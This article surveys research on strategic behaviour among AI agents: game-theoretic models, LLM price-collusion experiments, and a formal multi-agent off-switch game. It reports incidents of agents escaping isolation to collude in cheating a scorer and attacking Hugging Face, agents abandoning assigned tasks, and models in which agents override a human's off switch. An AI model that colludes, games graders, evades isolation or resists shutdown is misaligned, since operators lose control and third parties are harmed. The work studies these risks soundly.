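# Strategic behaviour among interacting AI agents and the failures it causes

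## What strategic behaviour among AI agents means

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight AI agents sold goods in a simulated market. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and aimed only to maximise its own profit. The agents could not message one another, but by watching a public board of listings they came to match prices to the penny.

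An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, running programs or placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text by training on a large amount of human writing. Many copies of one model can run at once, and each counts as a separate agent because it has its own instructions and history. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent, gives it instructions and is responsible for it. An agent behaves strategically when it chooses its actions by considering how it expects other agents, or its operator, to respond. For example, a seller behaves strategically if it keeps its price up because a cut would provoke its rivals, but not if it just adds a fixed markup to its costs.

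Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supplies the central concept. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no single agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. Suppose two selling agents, A and B, meet once and set their prices at the same moment. Each can hold its price high or undercut, with these payoffs (A's comes first):

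| | B holds | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A undercuts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A earns 3 by holding and 5 by undercutting. If B undercuts, A earns 0 by holding and 1 by undercutting. A earns more by undercutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both undercut and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by holding. This outcome is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to holding on its own would fall from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium because in every other outcome, an agent that is holding could earn more by undercutting. Game theorists call this game the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the two options cooperating (holding) and defecting (undercutting).

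Each agent did the best it could for its operator given what the other did, and testing either one alone would reveal nothing to correct. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that agents that faithfully serve different people can still end up in conflict if those people's interests diverge.

The agents in the pricing experiment met over many rounds, which can make undercutting unprofitable. An agent that undercuts gains 2 once, but if its rival then undercuts for good, it loses 2 in every later round. High prices can therefore last without any explicit agreement. Buyers, who are not included in the table, pay those prices.

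### Towards other agents and towards operators

An AI agent can act strategically towards other agents or towards the people in charge of it. It may bargain with other agents, threaten or deceive them, or form alliances with them. Agents may also hide what they are doing from their operators, cheat on a task together, or agree among themselves to stop following their instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another managed to communicate and worked together to cheat the scorer, the program that graded their runs. It also found that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

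Agents can behave strategically towards both their operators and each other in the same episode. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. In several runs, the agents acted strategically towards their operators by agreeing to hold a performance contest, after which the losers gave up the task their users had set. One agent also acted strategically towards its peers by looking for contest rules that would seem neutral to them but favour its own language.

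The distinction matters partly because an operator has a strong reason to search for agents that cheat it, but much less reason to search for a cartel that earns it money. It also matters for training. Anderson (2026) warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents with a strong habit of deferring to their group may be easier to draw into large-scale collusion, while agents trained to withstand exploitation by others may hold to their current goal and resist correction. If that is right, training that reduces one kind of failure can make another worse.

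### Judging by conduct

Testing for strategic behaviour doesn't require deciding whether a language model has stable goals, or any goals at all. The practical test is to change how others respond to an agent and see whether its choices change too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports such a test. Language-model sellers that could sustain high prices among themselves failed to do so against sellers running Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error. The high prices therefore depended on the co-player, meaning the other agent in the interaction.

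The same paper defends measuring outcomes on the grounds that the inner workings of these models are opaque, so checking whether high prices emerge and persist is the only feasible diagnostic at present. For example, in *Position* (2026), which argues for certifying AI systems before they make market decisions, agents told simply to maximise profit charged $1.669 on average. That is a little over two-fifths of the way from the competitive price of $1.473 to the monopoly price of $1.925.

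Outcomes can be misleading, though, because a high price can result from a mistake as well as from collusion. When *Position* posed the pricing task as a symbolic maths problem, the average price rose to $2.829, far above the monopoly level, but profits fell well below the competitive level, which suggests a mistake. Agents can also behave identically without any strategy, and this correlated behaviour is easy to mistake for coordination. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. They ran on the same model and started at the same time, and nothing suggests that they were anticipating one another.

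What agents write while they reason is useful evidence of whether they are behaving strategically, but it cannot settle the question without evidence of what they do. In one study covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, the model that colluded most stated its cooperative intent openly, but its written reasoning did not faithfully describe how it reached its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

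Researchers can still speak of goals when this helps them predict what happens. Hammond and colleagues take this approach, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, when they discuss the goals of whole groups. Anderson reads the Hugging Face attack as a sign that a goal, such as an intense drive for a high score, can be dangerous even if it appears only in certain situations. Many older accounts of AI risk instead feature an agent that secretly pursues one aim in every setting.

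### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to act together despite a shared goal. Agents share a goal if they win or lose as a team, but not if each wants the same prize for itself. In an experiment for the report, researchers trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The two rules were dangerous only in combination. Being able to communicate does not always help. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes more than 650 programming tasks for pairs of agents that could message each other, and reports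 that the models lack the coordination abilities needed to collaborate reliably.

Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome where at least one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Examples include wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake, and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 1. This is broader than everyday usage because it doesn't require one agent to attack another.

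Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, because it harms third parties or breaks the operators' rules. The classic case is a cartel, but the usual definitions fit AI agents badly. It can be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading program, and the distinction between explicit collusion, which involves communication, and tacit collusion, which does not, may blur when agents communicate in ways unlike human ones. Agents can also collude in this sense without being rivals. The agents on the July message board had a common interest in fooling the scorer, which their operator did not share.

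These failures call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as a true failure, which common standards and better error handling can reduce, but treats conflict and collusion as consequences of the agents' incentives. Hammond and colleagues similarly expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, but say that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* goes further and claims that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards such behaviour, whatever their safety training. That seems too strong, because incentives do not fully explain how agents behave. When Anthropic put different models into the same conflict over the rewritten software, some nearly always reached a truce and others mostly did not.

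The taxonomy also includes seven risk factors, which are conditions that make the failures more likely. These factors overlap, and the list is not presented as complete.

- Information asymmetries: an agent that knows something the others do not can deceive them, and bargains between them can fail.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or in their connections can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
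- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, can favour undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops that nobody can predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise miss joint gains, while agents that can do so can also make credible threats.
- Emergent agency: a group can have goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
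- Multi-agent security: groups of agents give attackers new methods and new targets.

When the report appeared in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its *New Report* announcement that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. In August 2026, Anderson, who works for the foundation, pointed to three prominent safety incidents within a year in which several agents had acted together.

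### What is old and what is new

Much of this behaviour is older than computers. Firms formed cartels, states ran arms races and colleagues covered for one another in front of their bosses. But several properties of AI agents change how these problems develop.

AI agents, unlike people, can be identical. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of running copies. Large teams of copies are already at work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model, that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because copies don't differ in temperament as people do, they are liable to make the same mistake together.

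The argument for undercutting in the prisoner's dilemma treats the other agent's choice as fixed. An agent that faces its own copy might instead reason that both will choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and it should cooperate. Hammond and colleagues trace this argument to several authors, including Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality. Actual copies may not cooperate, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, with communication allowed, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

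Trading programs interacted at machine speed before language-model agents existed. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Programs far simpler than today's agents contributed to the fall, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. Language-model agents bring machine speed to work that used to move at a human pace, such as negotiation and programming.

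AI agents can communicate easily. Those in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, by METR's count. But Anthropic notes that, for an agent, passing on the background to a task takes about as much effort as doing the task. So while a human organisation may spend weeks in meetings before it starts an expensive project, agents have less reason to talk first and may discover a clash only after they have acted.

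Holding an agent responsible is also difficult, because its operator can fork it (split it into copies that go separate ways) or give it an entirely different job. Measures against human cartels, such as fines and leniency for members who confess, assume that participants persist and have something to lose. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, draws on a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues to list obstacles to applying these measures to agents: attributing an act to a particular agent, keeping track of agents whose identity is fluid, and telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. An agent has no reputation or legal liability of its own, though its operator has both. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that ran in February 2026, shows that who should answer for which harm is still an open question.

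### Kinds of evidence

Formal proofs give certainty about idealised agents. For example, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (cited in Anderson) proved that a group may resist correction even though every member would accept it on its own. Such proofs cannot show how often real agents satisfy the assumptions.

Controlled experiments are the best source of evidence on causes because they let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the number of sellers or the wording of an instruction. Their weakness is that the setting is artificial. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* finds that most of the evidence on market conduct comes from simulated markets and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live one.

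Researchers can observe deployed systems to see what agents and simpler pricing programs do when real money or real users are involved. Causes are harder to identify this way, because firms choose when to adopt the software and much else changes at the same time. Live laboratories, in which researchers let agents use real tools and watch what they do, fall somewhere between observation and experiment.

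Investigations of incidents give the most detail but cover the fewest cases. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They could reconstruct which agent proposed what, and when. But they had no comparison group, and there was so much text that they had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They inferred the motives they report from what the agents in the transcripts wrote.

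## What formal models prove about groups of agents

Decades before AI agents existed, economists used a short calculation to show when repeated interaction makes it unprofitable for sellers to undercut one another. Three models published between 2024 and 2026 cover AI agents that a human can switch off, agents that serve different operators, and agents that pool their capabilities.

### Repeated games

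Suppose n sellers offer the same product and have the same costs. As long as they all keep the price high, they share a profit of 100 per round, so each earns 100/n. A seller that cuts its price slightly wins every customer and takes the whole 100 in that round. From then on the others sell at cost, so nobody earns a profit again. Game theorists call this retaliation the grim trigger.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a seller values later profits. The discount factor, δ, expresses this as a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next round counts as 90 today, and the same profit one round later counts as 81. A low δ can reflect a high interest rate or a high chance that the game will end before the next round.

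A seller that keeps to the high price for good earns

100/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (100/n) ÷ (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 100 once and then nothing. Collusion therefore sustains itself if (100/n) ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 100, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers can sustain collusion only if their discount factor is at least 0.5, while three need about 0.67 and eight need 0.875. Collusion gets harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking everyone else's.

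The sellers must also be willing to carry out the threat. They are willing to sell at cost, since a seller that raised its price while the others sold at cost would only lose its customers. And there must be no last round that everyone knows about. In a final round there are no later profits to lose, so every seller undercuts. Because the sellers foresee this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning leads them to undercut in every earlier round.

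Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the condition and show how it changes with the market. The required discount factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.93 if two sellers can change their prices only once every ten rounds, because a seller that cheats keeps its gain for longer. It rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 if each round has a 50% chance that a newcomer enters and sells at cost.

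Poor information can cause price wars even when nobody has cheated. Suppose each seller sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes for a round. A seller without customers then can't tell whether its rival cheated or demand vanished. It has to retaliate either way, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. If demand vanishes in a fifth of rounds, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.625 to sustain collusion, and if it vanishes in more than half of them, no discount factor is high enough.

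Software meets the basic condition very easily. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a program that resets its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999 per round, and the formula would allow a cartel of more than 7,000 sellers. A cartel that large is unrealistic, but the calculation suggests that impatience will rarely stop pricing agents from colluding, and that the obstacles are instead the difficulty of seeing what rivals do, the arrival of new sellers, and the difficulty of settling on a common price. Ivaldi and colleagues think settling on a price gets harder as the group grows, though they note that economists have studied this little.

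The folk theorem formalizes the difficulty of settling on one outcome. In a repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between sellers A and B, either seller can limit the other to 1 per round by always undercutting. Any feasible outcome that gives both an average of more than 1 can therefore be an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. For example, both could hold their prices in every round and earn 3 each. They could also alternate between rounds in which both hold and rounds in which only A undercuts (5 for A, 0 for B), so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because, under grim trigger, deviating would leave it with at most 1 in every later round. This arrangement is stable once the discount factor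 exceeds about 0.84. Undercutting in every round also remains an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are.

So the theory allows for the cartel, the unfair cartel and full competition among the same sellers in the same market. Ivaldi and colleagues say the theory doesn't predict which of the possible equilibria will emerge. Researchers have therefore had to measure price collusion among AI agents in simulated markets.

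### Two agents and one off switch

The sellers have conflicting interests, but problems can also arise among agents that want exactly what the human in charge wants, if they disagree about how to get it.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as the off-switch game. An agent is considering an action but does not know its value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. But a human who knows the true value will approve the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever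 there is any chance that the action is harmful. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to defer to them.

Humans do make mistakes, and the model allows for this by letting the human approve an action with probability e^(u/β) ÷ (e^(u/β) + 1). The larger β is, the more erratic the human. At β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove exactly when an agent still waits. If its belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits if and only if

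|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β.

When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the action to be worth 0.48 waits, one that expects 0.6 acts, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off. An agent defers less when it is more confident in its own judgement or less confident in the human's.

In work on single agents, *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate objectives in a strict order of priority, and proves that these are enough to make it corrigible without requiring it to be uncertain about what the human wants.

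Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already shown in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* that suitable beliefs can keep agents corrigible in some two-player cases. Agrawal and colleagues ask more generally whether agents that are each corrigible alone remain corrigible as a group. In their model, agents choose simultaneously and without communicating whether to act, wait or switch themselves off. Every agent receives the same payoff as the human. The agents may hold different beliefs about what that payoff will be, and each knows what the others believe. An agent is individually corrigible if it waits when all the others are off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather not wait.

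Their worked example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each under the control of one agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either of them. An agent that acts launches its campaign and overrides the manager's switch. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns that campaign's value, u₁ or u₂. If both run, they share the budget 40 to 60, and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but is erratic, with β = 1. These assumptions give the following expected payoffs (agent 1's comes first):

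| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. The same holds for agent 2 when agent 1 is off. Each agent narrowly passes the individual test.

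Now suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 from launching. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects only 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 now expects −0.10, but it would expect −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Both agents launching is the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random. By their own estimates, each would have done better if both had waited.

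The reason is that waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent believes is harmful. Launching removes that option, which an erratic manager might well choose.

Agrawal and colleagues give a general rule: when the other agent acts, the single-agent limit applies to what an agent's own action would add to the result. For agent 1, the addition is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). The agent expects this to be worth 0.384, but the limit for a quantity with this much uncertainty is only 0.16. So an agent that was just within the limit when acting alone is far above it when the other agent also acts. The rule also shows that both launching would still be an equilibrium if each agent expected 0.35 from its own campaign and −0.35 from the other's, so the example doesn't rely on 0.48 being so close to 0.5.

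The result depends on three conditions, one of which is that the human manager is fallible. If the manager always picked the best available option, waiting would be at least as good for an agent as acting, whatever the other agent did.

The example also depends on the two agents disagreeing. If they shared the same beliefs, they could not both want to add their campaign to the other's, because u₁ − u₂ and u₂ − u₁ can't both be positive. Two copies of one model with the same information would avoid this particular trap.

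The last condition is that the two actions interact. If the firm earned u₁ + u₂ when both campaigns ran, the other agent's choice would add the same amount to each of an agent's options and wouldn't affect the comparison between them. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, which they call knife-edge, a group of any size is corrigible if and only if every member is. With a fixed bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own would be adding 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5. But a small bonus only changes the behaviour of agents that were already near the limit, and one that expects 0.2 would still wait. They also report the failure under many other ways of combining two actions, including taking the better or the worse of the two.

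Unlike the agents in the model, real agents can often talk, act in sequence and learn from what others do. Communication might help them agree to wait, but it might also help them mislead one another. The most hopeful remedy that Agrawal and colleagues suggest is to design the system so that the effects of different agents' actions roughly add up, or to reward each agent in a way that accounts for its effect on the others. A firm could also take the more mundane step of keeping the launch button out of its agents' reach, which the model excludes by assuming that an agent can override the switch.

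### Agents that serve different operators

The advertising agents answer to one manager, but many agents will interact on behalf of different people, and a bad result can then have several causes. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these causes. In a delegation game, each operator has one agent, only the agents choose actions, and every outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for what the agents are pursuing and one for what their operators want.

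One example is two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. The cars weigh speed and comfort differently than their passengers do, and both face congestion if they choose the same road.

| Car 1's road, car 2's road | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
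| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. Their passengers then get a total payoff of 5, when they could have had 10.

Better cooperation between the cars to avoid congestion would not reliably solve the problem. The cars can raise their own total from 6 to 8 by taking different roads, and that total is the same whichever car takes which road. The passengers, however, get 6 from one arrangement and 10 from the other. Correcting car 1's goals works better. If car 1 had the same goals as its passenger, it would take the beachfront while car 2 stayed on the autobahn, and the passengers would get 10 without cooperation between the cars.

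Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its operator's. By a simplified version of the measure, car 1 scores 1/3 and car 2 scores 5/6.
- Individual capability is how much of the payoff available to it an agent secures, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match one another. The cars score 1/3.
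- Collective capability is how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium towards the best total they could reach. Cars that both end up on the autobahn score 0.

Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the operators' loss, meaning the gap between the best average payoff the operators could have had and the one they get. In words,

loss ≤ misalignment + r × (cost of mistakes + cost of failed cooperation) + remainder.

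The misalignment term adds up the gaps between each agent's preferences and its operator's, giving more weight to operators with more at stake. The loss from mistakes is what the agents can lose by responding imperfectly to one another. The loss from failed cooperation is the gap between the agents' total payoff in their worst equilibrium and their best possible total, multiplied by one minus their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the operators'. The remainder covers cases where the agents collectively give some operators' interests more weight than they deserve. It disappears if the agents all have the same preferences, or if they weigh the operators' interests in the right proportions. Collective alignment separately limits how far the best achievable outcome can fall short of giving everyone their favourite outcome.

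The bound contains several terms, so doing well on one of them does not guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma in which every agent has exactly its operator's preferences and makes no mistakes. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.99 and mutual defection gives each 0.01, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, and the operators lose 98% of the range between the best and worst conceivable results. Moving the cooperation payoff closer to 1 and the defection payoff closer to 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

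Giving the agents nearly identical preferences doesn't solve this either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, but whoever named it also gets a small bonus, and the other loses a small penalty. The players want almost the same thing, but each gains by naming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest sum allowed.

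Small mistakes can do just as much harm. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives both agents the best possible payoff. The game also has a nearly worthless outcome in which neither agent could gain more than a little by changing only its own action. Agents that settle for slightly less than the best response can get stuck there. In many other games small mistakes have only small effects, so this result shows a possibility rather than a general tendency.

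The four measures are independent, which is the result most relevant to testing. For any values of three of them, there is a game in which the fourth takes any given value. An agent with a perfect record of obeying its operator and pursuing its goals well may therefore still cooperate arbitrarily badly. Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play in random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, and estimating both kinds of capability required watching the agents alone as well as together.

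They also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and raised one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The operators' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, where coordinating is easy. In larger games, the upper bound on the loss was further from the actual loss, so it would poorly predict the loss in a large system.

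### Forbidden capabilities that only a pair can reach

In all the models so far, agents respond to incentives. A group can also become dangerous without any strategy, just by combining its members' abilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally proves this.

The model consists of a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, an agent that has all the capabilities in one set also gains the capabilities in another. To find what an agent can reach, one starts with the capabilities it has, applies every rule whose conditions it meets, and repeats until nothing new appears. An agent is safe if it can reach no forbidden capability.

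According to the theorem, two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe when they pool their capabilities. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, by which u₁ and u₂ together give f. Let f be forbidden. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't apply the rule, but the two agents together can. For example, u₁ might be reading confidential customer files, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f leaking the files.

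Spera calls this counterexample minimal because it needs all three capabilities and a rule that requires two of them at once. Each safe agent needs a capability of its own, and the forbidden capability must be one that neither has. If every rule had a single condition, any capability the pair reached would trace back step by step to one that an agent had at the start, and that agent could have reached it alone. A safety check that records only which single capability leads to which other one therefore cannot detect the problem.

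Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known of the same effect in systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The paper adds a version for AI agents and methods for checking them. If the rules are known, a particular group is easy to check by pooling its members' capabilities, applying the rules and seeing whether they produce anything forbidden. Writing down all the rules is likely to be the hard part in practice, because a check can't find a dangerous combination that nobody has listed.

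Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found at least one rule with several conditions in 42.6% of them. These rules describe steps with more than one prerequisite, such as a travel booking that needs both a price and a visa check. The figure doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous, and Spera does not present it as evidence of any actual safety incident.

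The theorem also assumes that the agents pool their capabilities. If they can't communicate or pass on results, their joint capabilities stay theoretical. Isolating agents from one another is therefore a sensible precaution, although it failed in the July 2026 incident.

### From proofs to real agents

These proofs are useful for refuting general claims. Anyone who argues that a system must be safe because each agent in it is safe has to explain why neither the advertising example nor the three-capability example applies. But both theorems show only that a failure exists for some beliefs, payoffs or rules, not how common those conditions are. The random games of Sourbut and colleagues come closer to showing how often failures occur, but nobody knows whether the situations deployed agents face resemble games with randomly drawn payoffs.

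The strategic models also assume that agents calculate well, and language models often don't. In the advertising example, agent 1 launches instead of waiting because launching raises its expected payoff by 0.02. A real agent might not notice such a small difference, and the manager would keep control. It could also err the other way and launch when, according to the theory, it should wait. The sellers in the repeated game hold their prices because they compare two infinite sums, whereas a language model might hold its price because its training data contain many stories about price wars. The formula would then poorly predict what happens when the number of sellers changes. Weak optimisation doesn't make a group safe either, because the games with small mistakes show that nearly rational agents can do far worse than perfectly rational ones.

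Estimating how often real groups fail requires measurement. For example, researchers can give the same task to one agent and to a team of agents running the same model, then compare how well each stays aligned.

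## Experiments on price collusion in simulated markets

Economists study collusion in two standard market models, and researchers now put language-model agents in both. In Bertrand competition, each seller sets a price, and buyers then decide how much to buy and from whom. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The reference points in both models are the competitive equilibrium, where each firm does the best it can for itself in a single round, and the monopoly outcome, which one owner of all the firms would choose.

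Researchers measure collusion by where a result lies between these two points:

degree of collusion = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A profit ratio of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The same ratio can be calculated for prices, but the two can differ. A price above the monopoly level scores more than 1, even though the sellers earn less than they would at the monopoly price.

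### Programs that learned to punish

Most of this work builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), an experiment in which the sellers in a Bertrand market were Q-learning programs. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. The programs had no instructions to cooperate or retaliate and could not communicate, but they still ended up charging more than the competitive price.

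Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to discover how profitable undercutting was. They forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded with cuts of its own, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds, which showed that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives two reasons why economists doubted that Q-learning programs would collude in real markets: the programs need a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit them. Calvano's programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, which would be centuries at one price change a day. Researchers also disagree about what the programs learn. *Institutional AI* cites work by Abada and Lambin (2023) suggesting that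 some apparent collusion may result only from programs exploring too little.

### Language models in the same market

Language models are trained before they enter the market, so the objection about slow learning does not apply to them. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market as Calvano's and ran it for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent saw its own cost, an upper limit on what customers would pay, the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it wrote to itself. The researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

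In this market a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The competitive price is above cost because the two products differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts wins only some of its rival's customers.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. One then repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability, while the other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profitability prompt produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to a monopolist's.

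The prompts alone do not seem to explain the high prices. The profitability prompt may have discouraged price cuts, but prices also stayed well above the competitive level with the undercutting prompt, which encouraged them. The two groups also did not differ in what they knew about demand. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

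Prompt wording also mattered in auctions, where bidders collude by bidding low. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally. Each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when the prompt mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often. A business owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about collusion.

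Another prompt told the pricing agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Impatience should make collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.685. The agents also mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often as with the undercutting prompt. This is only weak evidence that the agents ignore incentives, since the prompt gave no discount rate and two fairly impatient sellers can still collude in theory. But it suggests that telling an agent to care less about the future is a poor way to make it compete.

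### Strategy or error

Agents could also charge too much because they are bad at finding the best price. To check for this, Fish and colleagues first tested each model as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in all three of its runs, while GPT-3.5, two Claude models and a Llama model never settled on the monopoly price. GPT-4 could therefore solve the basic pricing problem, but competing is harder because the best price changes whenever the rival's price does.

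The researchers also tested whether fear of a price war affected the agents' prices. They rewound runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Across 3,024 such trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Using sentences about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038. Because the effects went in opposite directions, erasing the notes cannot explain both. Both effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92.

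The evidence of actual punishment is weaker. In ordinary play, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, a rival with the profitability prompt charged only about 0.01 less in the next round. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Both responses are far milder than the grim trigger in theoretical models. Cheating was also profitable when the researchers paired agents with different prompts, as the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Apparently these agents kept prices high partly because they expected undercutting to start a price war, even though they would have retaliated only slightly themselves. That would help explain why *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that high prices collapsed against Q-learning sellers.

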